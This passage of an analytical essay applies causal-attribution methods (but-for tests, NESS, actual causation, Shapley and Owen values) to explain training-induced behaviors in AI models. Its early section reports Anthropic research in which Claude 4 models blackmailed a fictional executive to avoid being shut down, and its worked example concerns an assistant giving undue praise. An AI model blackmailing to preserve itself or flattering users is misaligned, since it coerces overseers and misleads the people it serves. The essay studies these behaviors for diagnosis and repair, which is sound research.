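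Early in the same account, OpenAI wrote that "many small incentives" shape a model's behavior, but it identified only one, the Nerdy reward. There are good practical reasons for naming it. OpenAI controlled the reward, the audit linked it to this particular habit, and users would lose very little if its preference for goblins were removed. The habit also required pretraining text about goblins, but deleting folklore from the corpus would be expensive and would make the model worse at discussing folklore.

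This justifies removing the reward first, which is a weaker claim than saying the reward caused most of the goblins. An engineer who took "root cause" literally might have removed the reward and left the fine-tuning data unchanged. OpenAI changed both, so its fix went beyond the cause it had named. Because OpenAI had also chosen both the reward and the data, naming the reward as the root cause does little to settle how accountable the company is.

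### A similar investigation at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), an investigation Anthropic published in May 2026, does include retraining. It examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In one test, the model learned from a fictional company's email that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair.

The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from other parts of training, such as capabilities training, or safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. They concluded that the third was "largely responsible". At the time, the great majority of Anthropic's safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the tests let it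 act through email. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character.

The researchers trained a base model further on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, to change what it had learned in pretraining. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The result is stronger evidence than either OpenAI investigation provides, because it compares models trained with and without a particular input. But reducing blackmail this way doesn't establish what caused it, because enough stories about admirable AIs might outweigh a bad tendency from any source.

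The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues point out that even their baseline model improved during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail. But the run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it hardly tests whether blackmail had spread from capabilities training.

They also tested the steps they used to create one set of safety examples, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Training on the finished examples lowered the rate of misconduct in three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent, but without the rewriting the rate fell only to 19 percent. The researchers credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction. The comparison supports that figure as the effect of adding the rewriting to the other steps,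 but the rewriting could not have produced the reduction alone, because it relied on questions and draft answers from earlier steps.

Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which Anthropic gave a simpler explanation. The company called internet text about evil AIs the "original source" of the behavior and said its later training had made the problem neither worse nor better. This explanation and the one that blames a gap in safety training can both be true, because the first compares the actual corpus with one that lacks such text, while the second compares the actual safety training with training that covers tool use. The experiments cannot test the first comparison directly, because they added training after pretraining and left the original corpus unchanged.

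## Removing one input at a time

When Anthropic's researchers skipped the step of rewriting their safety examples, the rate of misconduct stayed high. Their comparison was a version of the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) traces the test back at least to David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases (lawsuits over harm). The test suits training well because engineers can remove an input and run the pipeline again, while a court can only imagine what would have happened. But the resulting numbers are not shares of the behavior, and in some pipelines every input fails the test.

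### Adding one input or taking one away

In the invented case, the company can measure the effect of a single input either by adding it to a pipeline with none of the three inputs or by removing it from the full pipeline.

| Input | Rise when added alone (points) | Fall when removed from the full pipeline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 38 |
| S | 1 | 36 |
| R | 6 | 43 |
| Sum | 9 | 117 |
| Sum as a share of the 48-point rise | 19 percent | 244 percent |

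The figures for adding an input are useful to someone whose pipeline has none of the three. Suppose another company uses general seed prompts, an accuracy-only reward model and no principle about encouragement, and is considering adopting P. If its pipeline is otherwise similar, it should expect praise to rise by 2 points, so a warning that P adds 38 points would badly mislead it.

Removal effects are useful to a company that already has the assistant and wants to repair it. P's removal effect is the difference between the current assistant and the one users would have if the company deleted P. The company is choosing a change and doesn't need to divide responsibility among the inputs, so it doesn't matter that P does little alone or that its 38 points overlap with R's 43.

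A removal effect holds only for the next change to the current pipeline. Once the company has deleted P, replacing R would lower the rate from 12 to 3 percent, a fall of 9 points instead of 43. The company therefore needs new removal effects before it makes a second repair.

### Why the percentages can exceed 100

Epidemiologists get similar totals when they estimate each cause's share of a disease. An *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. If the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every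 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 percent.

Both figures are correct, although they add up to 142 percent. Some people get cancer only because they both smoke and drink, and their cases belong in both counts.

Rothman's model of *sufficient causes* explains the overlap. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, each of which is a *component cause*. *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction* (Schwartz, 2006) describes the usual diagram, a pie that produces the disease only when every slice is in place. Different patients can get the same disease from different pies. Removing one slice prevents every case that needed it, even if nobody has identified the other slices. A removal effect is therefore a sound guide to repair, but it doesn't measure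 an input's share of responsibility.

Phenylketonuria is the standard example. People with this inherited condition cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food, and can develop intellectual disability without treatment. The disability requires both the faulty gene and the phenylalanine, so genes and diet each account for 100 percent of these cases, for a total of 200 percent. Doctors prevent the harm by changing the diet, without first having to work out what share of it is genetic.

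Because of the overlap, the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than the whole. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health that attributed as much as 40 percent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 percent was left. They were wrong because one case can need both smoking and asbestos, and it then counts toward both. Rothman and Greenland write that the sum over all the component causes "has no upper limit." An engineer would make the critics' mistake by arguing that P accounts for 38 of the 48 points of praise, so R can account for at most 10.

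Even experts who warned against this reading have encouraged it. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes a table of the causes of cancer that the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. They told readers not to add the percentages together, but their best estimates came to 97 percent, and many people took the table for a complete division. When Peto published a new version in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more."

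The pies also account for the company's 117 points. Suppose its test has 100 prompts and that each prompt that receives undue praise has exactly one minimal set of inputs that produces it. The interaction terms calculated earlier then count the prompts for each set:

- 2 prompts get praise with none of the inputs.
- 2 need only P, 1 needs only S and 6 need only R.
- 2 need P and S, 4 need P and R, and 3 need S and R.
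- 30 need all three.

Removing P ends the praise on the 2 + 2 + 4 + 30 = 38 prompts that need P. Removing S ends it on 36 prompts, and removing R ends it on 43. These effects add up to 117 because the sum counts the 9 prompts that need one input once, the 9 that need two inputs twice, and the 30 that need all three inputs three times (9 + 18 + 90).

The eight rates fit this division but do not prove it. For some prompts, either P or S might be enough, and each such prompt would cancel out one that needs both when the interaction is calculated. The 2-point interaction between P and S could come from 2 prompts that need both, or from 3 that need both and 1 for which either is enough. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an extreme example with two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Either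 exposure alone makes only the first person ill, and the two together make both people ill, so the effects look exactly additive.

Epidemiologists cannot check such cases directly, because nobody lives the same years both with and without an exposure. The company can give all eight models the same prompt and see which ones praise the plan, although chance differences between training runs would make the result less clear. The removal effects are correct either way, since they depend only on the rates.

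### When either input would have been enough

When causes duplicate each other, their attributable fractions can add up to zero. Krieger's claim that the fractions must total more than 100 percent whenever several factors contribute to an outcome is therefore too strong. In one of Halpern's examples, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have started the fire. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test, neither caused it.

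Suppose a different pipeline contains both flattering fine-tuning answers and a reward model that favors flattery. Either one alone produces flattery at a rate of 50 percent, and so do both together. Each therefore has a removal effect of zero, although removing both would end the behavior. An engineer who finds only zeros can correctly conclude that no single repair will work, but not that the inputs don't matter, and should try removing them in pairs. OpenAI's goblins could be such a case, if the creature-filled fine-tuning data would have kept the habit going without the Nerdy reward.

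The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in 1985, building on work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Under the *NESS test*, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The conditions in the set must have actually existed, and together they must be enough for the outcome, but not enough without the cause. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen are enough for a forest fire, but dry wood and oxygen alone are not, so the lightning is a cause. The match is also a cause, because the same is true when it replaces the lightning in the set.

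The test also works when no condition is enough by itself. Wright's article, as described in adambrown.info's *wright causation in tort law*, gives a pollution case in which seven defendants each discharge one unit and five units are enough to cause the injury. The injury would still have happened if any one defendant had discharged nothing. But each unit belongs to a set of five that would not be enough without it, so all seven are causes. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat the but-for test as a corollary of this broader test, one that works only when no cause is redundant.

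One objection to the NESS test, raised in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), is that it doesn't define "sufficient." This matters most when one cause takes effect before another can. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Hardly anyone would say that Billy broke the bottle, but his throw might seem to have been sufficient too, because he never misses. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) draws on a fuller version of Wright's test, in which a cause can lead to its effect through a chain of steps that each pass the test. Billy's chain is missing a step because his rock never hit an intact bottle.

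Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more formal definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event. It starts from a list of variables, such as whether lightning struck, and equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, one event is then an actual cause of another if three conditions hold:

1. Both events happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which changing the first event changes the second. Under that setting, the second event must still happen when the first does, even if steps between them are put back to what they actually were.
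3. The cause includes nothing superfluous, such as a sneeze by the arsonist.

In the setting where the arsonist doesn't use his match, the forest fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The same argument works for the match. For the bottle, we test Billy's throw in the setting where Suzy doesn't throw. But when we restore the intermediate step to what actually happened, Billy's rock doesn't hit, so the bottle stays whole even though he throws, and he fails the second condition. If the list of variables left out whose rock hit, Billy and Suzy would both count as causes.

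Testing a checkpoint saved between training stages is like seeing whose rock hit. Suppose the flattering fine-tuning answers had already raised the rate of flattery to 50 percent. Training with the reward model then left the rate there, but would have raised a neutral model to the same rate. A company that tested only finished models would call both inputs causes. If it also tested the checkpoint between the two stages, it could see that the fine-tuning had produced the flattery and the reward model had not.

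Philosophers have not settled on one definition of actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) mentions dozens of variations on Pearl's approach, adds twelve more, and recommends one of them.

### Scoring how close an input came to being decisive

Under the definition by Halpern and Pearl, the lightning is a cause both when either source of fire is enough and when wet wood needs the two together. These seem like different degrees of responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a score that separates them. An actual cause has a *degree of responsibility* of:

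1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Jointly necessary inputs each score 1, because the outcome depends on each of them and N is 0. If two inputs are each sufficient, one must be removed before the outcome depends on the other, so N is 1 and both score 1/2. In an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1. In the pollution case, two other defendants would have to stop before one unit became decisive, so each defendant scores 1/3.

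The score also depends on the alternative each vote is compared with. If the eleven voters could only vote for the winner or stay home, ten would have to stay home before the remaining vote decided the election, so each voter would score 1/11.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But it lowers an input's score only for redundancy, however many other inputs were also needed. Fifty jointly necessary inputs would each score 1, the same as a single input that was sufficient by itself. Dividing responsibility into shares that add up to 100 percent therefore requires another rule. The scores also don't account for what anyone knew at the time, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that does.

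An engineer can use the score to see how many changes a repair needs. Changing an input that scores 1 is enough by itself, while changing an input that scores 1/2 makes a difference only if the engineer also changes one other input.

### The scores depend on the cut-off

The definition requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so the company again has to choose the rate at which its assistant counts as having the behavior. At a cut-off of 20 percent, P, S and R are all necessary, so each scores 1.

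At a cut-off of 10 percent, only R is necessary, so R still scores 1. Deleting P alone would not bring the rate below 10 percent. But if the company first replaced S, the rate would be 14 percent, and deleting P would then lower it to 8. P scores 1/2 because it takes one other change to make P decisive, and S scores 1/2 for the same reason.

These are only two of the possible results. The following table covers every cut-off above 4 percent that the full pipeline reaches. A model counts as having the behavior if its rate is at or above the cut-off.

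| Cut-off (percent) | Inputs that are enough | P | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4, up to 7 | R alone, or P and S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Above 7, up to 8 | R alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 8, up to 12 | R with either P or S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Above 12, up to 14 | P and R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 14, up to 50 | P, S and R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the cut-off rises, the score for S goes from 1/2 to 0, back to 1/2, to 0 again and then to 1. With a cut-off of 13 percent, S is not a cause. That result is also fragile, because it depends on a 2-point gap between the rates of 12 and 14 percent, and rates in this example vary by about 3 points between training runs.

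The cut-off also hides the size of the effects. With a cut-off of 20 percent, P would score 1 whether deleting it left a rate of 12 percent or 19 percent. The removal effect would be 38 points in the first case and 31 in the second, so the company would learn more from it about what the repair would achieve.

Halpern accepts that such verdicts hold only within a chosen model of the situation. He counts this as an advantage because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model represents the situation better, which he thinks is the right question. Some cut-offs have better grounds than others. If the company had decided before training never to release an assistant that praised plans 10 percent of the time or more, the scores at 10 percent would show how each input helped to break that rule, and that replacing R alone would have prevented it. Someone who picks the cut-off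 after seeing the rates can choose one that produces the scores they want. For example, whoever chose the seed prompts would have a reason to argue for 13 percent.

The company could avoid a cut-off on the rate by scoring individual responses, since each one either gives undue praise or does not. If the prompts divide into the sets listed earlier, P scores 1 for 38 of the 50 responses with undue praise and 0 for the other 12, an average of 0.76. The averages for S and R are 0.72 and 0.86. With no redundancy, these averages are the removal effects divided by 50, so they add no information. Someone still has to decide how much praise is too much for each plan, but measuring the behavior rate already required that decision.

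## Dividing the total with the Shapley value

Removal effects and degrees of responsibility don't divide the 48-point rise among P, S and R. Anyone who has to divide it, for example to pay the suppliers of different inputs, needs a rule for the 39 points that arise only when inputs are combined. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in explaining changes in business statistics. If the parts of an explanation must add up to the whole change, someone has to decide how to distribute the effects that several factors produce together.

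They use the *Shapley value*, which is the effect of adding an input, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Wang and colleagues calculated this average for training examples. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how players can share what they earn as a group.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose the company starts with none of the three inputs and introduces them one at a time, which it can do in six possible orders. In the order P, S, R, the rate of praise goes from 2 percent to 4, 7 and then 50, so P adds 2 points, S adds 3 and R adds 43. In the order R, P, S, it goes from 2 percent to 8, 14 and then 50, so R adds 6 points, P adds 6 and S adds 36.

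| Order | P (points) | S (points) | R (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, R | 2 | 3 | 43 |
| P, R, S | 2 | 36 | 10 |
| S, P, R | 4 | 1 | 43 |
| S, R, P | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| R, P, S | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| R, S, P | 38 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 15 | 13.5 | 19.5 |

Every row adds up to 48, so the averages do too. R's share is 40.6 percent of the rise, P's is 31.3 percent and S's is 28.1 percent. The company needs no new training runs to calculate these shares, because the eight rates it already has cover every step.

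The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every combination C that leaves out i. |C| is the number of inputs in C, and v is the behavior rate. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. For R, it is 1/3 when C is empty, 1/6 when C is P or S alone, and 1/3 when C contains both:

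6/3 + 10/6 + 9/6 + 43/3 = 19.5

The average effects from the factorial experiment weighted the same four numbers equally. For the three inputs, these effects add up to only 40.5 points, which is less than the total rise, so they can't be used as shares of it.

There is a quicker way to get the Shapley value from the interaction terms. Each term appears at the moment when the last of its members joins, and every member comes last equally often. The members therefore share the term equally:

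- P: 2 + 2/2 + 4/2 + 30/3 = 15
- S: 1 + 2/2 + 3/2 + 30/3 = 13.5
- R: 6 + 4/2 + 3/2 + 30/3 = 19.5

Averaging makes the shares less noisy than the interaction terms. With the 3-point variation between training runs assumed earlier, one run for each of the eight combinations gives R's share a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the three-way term. But eight runs would not establish the ranking, because R leads P by only 4.5 points and P leads S by only 1.5, and each difference has a standard error of 3.

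### What the axioms rule out

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced a set of axioms in 1953, and only his formula satisfies them all. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the difference between the rate with all the inputs and the rate with none.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs get equal shares if they add the same amount to every combination of the others.
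- *Nullity*: an input that never changes the rate gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if one measure is a weighted sum of two others, each input's share of it is the same weighted sum of its shares of those two.

Efficiency, symmetry and nullity still allow many divisions. For these eight models, the company could give each input 16 points, or divide the rise in proportion to the inputs' separate effects or their removal effects. Linearity excludes all of these as general rules. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls linearity "not nearly so innocent" as the other requirements, and adds that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning.

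Linearity is a reasonable requirement for behavior rates. Suppose half the company's test prompts are about business plans and half are about poems. The overall rate is the average of the rates for the two halves. Linearity guarantees that each input's share of the overall rise is also the average of its shares for business plans and for poems. Without it, the company could change how much credit each input gets by analyzing the two halves separately.

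However, the axioms apply only after the company has chosen a scale. If it divides the rise in the logarithm of the rate instead of the rise in points, R's share grows from 41 to 48 percent and S's falls from 28 to 22 percent. Each calculation satisfies every axiom on its own scale.

### Joint effects and the length of the list

Suppose that n inputs together produce an effect and that any smaller group of them produces none. The whole effect then appears when the last input joins. Each input comes last in 1/n of the possible orders in which they can join, so the Shapley value gives each 1/n of the effect. Each of two inputs would get half, and each of fifty would get 2 percent.

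The fraction depends only on how many inputs the investigator lists. If one of the fifty were a carefully written principle and another a typing error in a configuration file, each would still get a 2 percent share. Two thirds of P's 15 points come from dividing a joint effect this way.

The company could also add the base model to its own list, with an untrained network as the contrast. The rate without pretraining would be zero, so there would be 50 points to divide. Pretraining would get 17 of them, R 12.8, P 10.5 and S 9.7. Pretraining would become the largest contributor, although the assistant would be the same. An untrained network is a poor contrast for the reasons given earlier, but adding any other necessary input would also reduce the shares of P, S and R.

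The Shapley value also gives the same division in some very different situations. The table below compares two pipelines in which two inputs together produce a behavior at a rate of 50 percent. In one pipeline both inputs are necessary, and in the other either is enough.

| | Both necessary | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither input (percent) | 0 | 0 |
| Rate with only one input (percent) | 0 | 50 |
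| Rate with both inputs (percent) | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each input (points) | 25 | 25 |
| Removal effect of each input (points) | 50 | 0 |
| Interaction term (points) | 50 | −50 |

Removing one input ends the behavior in the first pipeline but changes nothing in the second. Equal shares are reasonable in both cases because nothing distinguishes one input from the other, but they would not help an engineer choose a repair.

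### Splitting and grouping inputs

The company has counted R as one input, but it could reasonably count two. Its staff trained the reward model on comparisons between answers, and they made those comparisons with a rubric that defined warmth. Suppose that each of these is useless without the other, so that a reward model made with only one of them has the same effect as the accuracy-only model. The list then has four inputs, and the comparisons and the rubric each get:

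6/2 + 4/3 + 3/3 + 30/4 = 12.83

Together, the parts of R get 25.7 points, or 53.5 percent of the rise, whereas R got 40.6 percent as a single input. P's share falls from 15 points to 11.8, and S's from 13.5 to 10.5. The trained models are the same in both cases, so someone could shift blame to the reward model just by splitting it into more inputs.

Splitting can also lower a share. If R consisted of two interchangeable copies and either was enough, the copies would get only 13.3 points between them, or 28 percent. Kumar and colleagues explain why with an example in which one of two inputs is copied exactly. Before the copying, the input gets half of what it adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds when it comes last. Afterwards, the input and its copy together get two thirds of what the input adds when it comes first plus one third of what it adds when it comes last. R adds more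 when it comes late, so copying lowers its share.

Similar datasets usually show the opposite pattern, because each adds more when the others are absent, and participants can then gain by copying. In *FedMark-FM*, Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) design a market for the data and components used to adapt large models. They give the example of a participant who copies a hospital's collection of documents and sells it under another identity. Their payment rule penalizes duplicates, which makes sense for a market but also means that the Shapley value alone did not give them the payments they wanted.

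One remedy is the *Owen value*, which keeps the members of a group together. It averages over all orders of the groups and all orders of the members within each group. If the comparisons and the rubric form one group, they again get 19.5 points in total, or 9.75 each, and P and S get their original shares.

This works only if the investigator has chosen the right groups. Suppose the company leaves R whole and puts P and S together because the same team prepared the fine-tuning data. Introducing this group first adds 5 points, and introducing it after R adds 42, so P and S together get the average, 23.5. R gets the other 24.5, or 51 percent of the rise. Grouping the data by team is enough to raise R's share by about 10 percentage points.

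Some groupings are better justified than others. If nobody would keep the rubric after discarding the comparisons, it makes sense to treat the two as one input, because "the rubric alone" is not a realistic alternative. But this justification depends on what the company might do, which the behavior rates don't measure.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, propose giving inputs that interact a single joint share. They use the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with all three variables equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value gives each variable 1 of the 3 points, although changing X₂ or X₃ to 0 would lower the result by 2 and changing X₁ to 0 would lower it by only 1. Their method instead gives 1 point to X₁ and 2 points to X₂ and X₃ jointly. It would give all 48 points to P, S and R jointly. This avoids an arbitrary division and would be enough for an engineer, but three suppliers who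 each had to be paid would still need separate shares.

### Orders that could not have happened

The ordinary Shapley value averages over every order, but some orders include pipelines that nobody could run. A filter, for example, can't do anything until there are examples to filter. Suppose a behavior occurs at a rate of 2 percent without fine-tuning, 10 percent after fine-tuning on generated examples, and 30 percent if a filter first selects among those examples. Calculating the ordinary value requires making up a rate for the filter without any examples. If that rate is 2 percent, the examples get 18 percentage points and the filter gets 10. If only the possible order counts, the examples get 8 and the filter gets 20.

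*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2025) describes three kinds of dependence that can make an order unrealistic. Synthetic data may depend on its source data, a service such as filtering depends on the data it processes, and a late dataset depends on the model that earlier training produced. The paper's method sorts inputs into ordered groups and averages only over orders that keep the groups in sequence. Each group receives exactly what it adds to the groups before it. This avoids relying on made-up rates for combinations that cannot exist.

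A more general version, which Faigle and Kern introduced in 1992, averages equally over all the orders that a set of constraints allows. Frye and colleagues allow any weighting of the orders. Their *asymmetric Shapley values* satisfy efficiency, nullity and linearity, but generally not symmetry. An investigator could even put all the weight on one order. If that order is P, S, R, then P gets 2 points, S gets 3 and R gets 43, which is 90 percent of the rise. If it is R, S, P, then P gets 38 points and R gets 6.

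In the filter example, there is a factual reason to exclude an order, but no such reason applies to P, S and R. The company trained all eight models, including one with R and neither P nor S. Reinforcement learning with R came after fine-tuning, but R need not come last in the calculation, because the company could have chosen R first and decided about the principle and the prompts later. Using the order of the training stages would be a choice about how to assign credit.

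Frye and colleagues openly leave this choice to the investigator, who can put causes before their effects to emphasize root causes, or do the reverse to emphasize immediate causes. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. A person's sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature when they required sex, age, race and native country to come before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex helped to predict several of the later features, so by coming first it got credit for information that they also carried.

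Coming early in the order earns an input more credit if its information overlaps with that of others, but less if it is useful mainly in combination with them. This follows from how order restrictions treat joint effects. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states as an axiom that when several inputs have a purely joint effect, only those that do not have to precede another member of the group may receive credit for it.

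Tran-Truong and colleagues adopt a similar axiom for the components of a deployed system, which they put in order of use, from document retrieval to safety data. They prove that only one rule satisfies this axiom and four standard ones, and call it the unique rule that respects the causal order. The axiom assumes that the last component deserves all the credit for a joint effect, so the proof does not settle whether it does.

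Their experiments suggest that the choice between ordered and unordered values affects payments more than performance. In a document retrieval test, the two values had a rank correlation of 0.76, and the sets of contributors they selected overlapped by about two thirds. In a separate test, accuracy differed by only 0.004, with an uncertainty of 0.014. They conclude that using the ordered value is a choice about fair payment. But Zheng and colleagues found practical benefits when they used their ordered values to choose datasets for fine-tuning in several stages, so the order can also matter for deciding what to buy.

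When there is no good reason to prefer one order, averaging over all orders is a natural choice. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) use the Shapley value in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* because they consider dependence on a single order arbitrary. They also show that leaving an intermediate variable out of a causal chain can change the result, so the average still depends on how the investigator describes the system.

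An investigator can at least show how much the weighting matters by changing one contributor's weight while holding the others fixed, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* recommends. For example, giving R four times the weight of P or S would put it last in two thirds of the orders instead of one third and raise its share from 19.5 points to 31.6. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to a group of language models, using people's preferences between the models' answers. Different settings gave substantially different valuations of the same data.

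### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) arrives at similar shares by a different method. Its example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the paper's Norwegian data, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both.

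Luo and colleagues begin with what would have happened to a particular worker under each combination of exposures. Nobody can observe all of these outcomes, but there are fewer possibilities if neither exposure ever prevents cancer. They call each possibility a *latent causal type* and assign responsibility for each one. An exposure that made no difference for that type gets nothing, and two active exposures split the responsibility equally.

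| When this worker would have developed cancer | Probability (percent) | Smoking's share (percent) | Asbestos's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.7 to 78.9 | 50 | 50 |
| With smoking, regardless of asbestos | 6.2 to 18.4 | 100 | 0 |
| With asbestos, regardless of smoking | 0 to 12.2 | 0 | 100 |
| With either exposure | 0 to 12.2 | 50 | 50 |
| Even with neither | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

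The four risks do not determine how common most of these types are. For every two workers, one who needed both exposures and one for whom either was enough, we could substitute one whose cancer depended only on smoking and one whose cancer depended only on asbestos. All four risks would stay the same. But the average responsibility would also stay the same, because smoking gets a total of 100 percent from either pair (50 + 50 or 100 + 0). The unknown proportions therefore cancel out, provided that the exposures are not confounded with other causes of cancer. The results are:

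- Smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77 percent
- Asbestos: (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 45.57 percent

The remaining 2.66 percent belongs to the background risk, which is 0.12 / 4.51.

These shares are the Shapley values divided by the total risk of 4.51 percent. Smoking adds 0.83 percentage points when it comes first and 3.84 when it comes after asbestos. The average is 2.335 points, or 51.77 percent of the total. Asbestos adds 0.55 points when it comes first and 3.56 when it comes after smoking, for an average of 2.055 points, or 45.57 percent of the total.

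The difference between the two shares depends only on the difference between 0.95 and 0.67, the risks from each exposure alone, and on the total risk, which the calculation divides by. Smoking gets the larger share because it is more dangerous alone, although most of the risk to this worker came from the combination.

The same reasoning gives the Shapley value a concrete meaning in the invented case if, as before, each test prompt that receives undue praise has exactly one minimal set of inputs that produces the praise. If the company divides responsibility for each of the 50 flattering responses equally among the inputs in its set, P gets the equivalent of 15 responses, S gets 13.5 and R gets 19.5. The other 2 responses would have occurred anyway. These are 30, 27, 39 and 4 percent of the total.

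With three inputs, however, an equal split can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose a prompt gets praise only with R and at least one of P and S. All three inputs are active, so an equal split would give each a third. The Shapley value gives R two thirds and P and S one sixth each, because R completes the required set in four of the six orders in which the inputs can be added, while P and S each complete it in one. Luo and colleagues prove their results only for two causes and say that extending them to three or more is difficult.

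They also compare the equal split with three other rules for the same worker.

| Rule | Smoking (percent) | Asbestos (percent) | Background (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active exposures | 51.77 | 45.57 | 2.66 |
| Larger share for background risks | 32.55 | 30.07 | 37.38 |
| More responsibility for smoking | 61.15 to 62.37 | 35.23 to 36.45 | 2.39 |
| More responsibility for the workplace | 40.20 to 41.42 | 56.19 to 57.41 | 2.39 |

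The last two rules give only bounds because the unknown proportions no longer cancel out. Under the workplace rule, smoking gets 40 percent when both exposures were necessary and 30 percent when either was enough, for a total of 70. Smoking gets 80 percent when only smoking mattered and nothing when only asbestos did, for a total of 80, so replacing one pair of workers with the other changes the average.

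But the bounds are only about 1.2 percentage points wide, while the choice of rule moves smoking's share from about 33 percent to about 62 percent and determines whether smoking or asbestos gets the larger share. Even knowing the causal types perfectly would therefore settle very little of the disagreement.

The facts can matter more than the rule. Luo and colleagues also tried an invented risk of 4.00 percent for asbestos alone and left the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then had the larger share under all four rules, although its share ranged from about 45 percent to more than 86 percent.

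### A fair division or an explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is uninformative about functions that are not additive, at least for someone who wants to know what a change would do. They study its use for explaining a model's prediction, where the "players" are the features of a case, such as a person's age and income. One of their examples is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero:

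f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

The calculation replaces any missing feature with its average effect. Because the averages are zero, every incomplete combination has a value of zero, and the whole product appears only when the last feature is added. Each feature therefore gets an equal share, f(x)/d, whatever its own value is. If the features are 10, 5 and 1, the product is 50 and each gets 16.7. Yet increasing the 10 to 11 raises the product to 55, while increasing the 1 to 2 raises it to 100.

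A large share can also suggest the wrong action. In another of their examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. This might encourage the person to increase x, but 2 is already the highest possible score.

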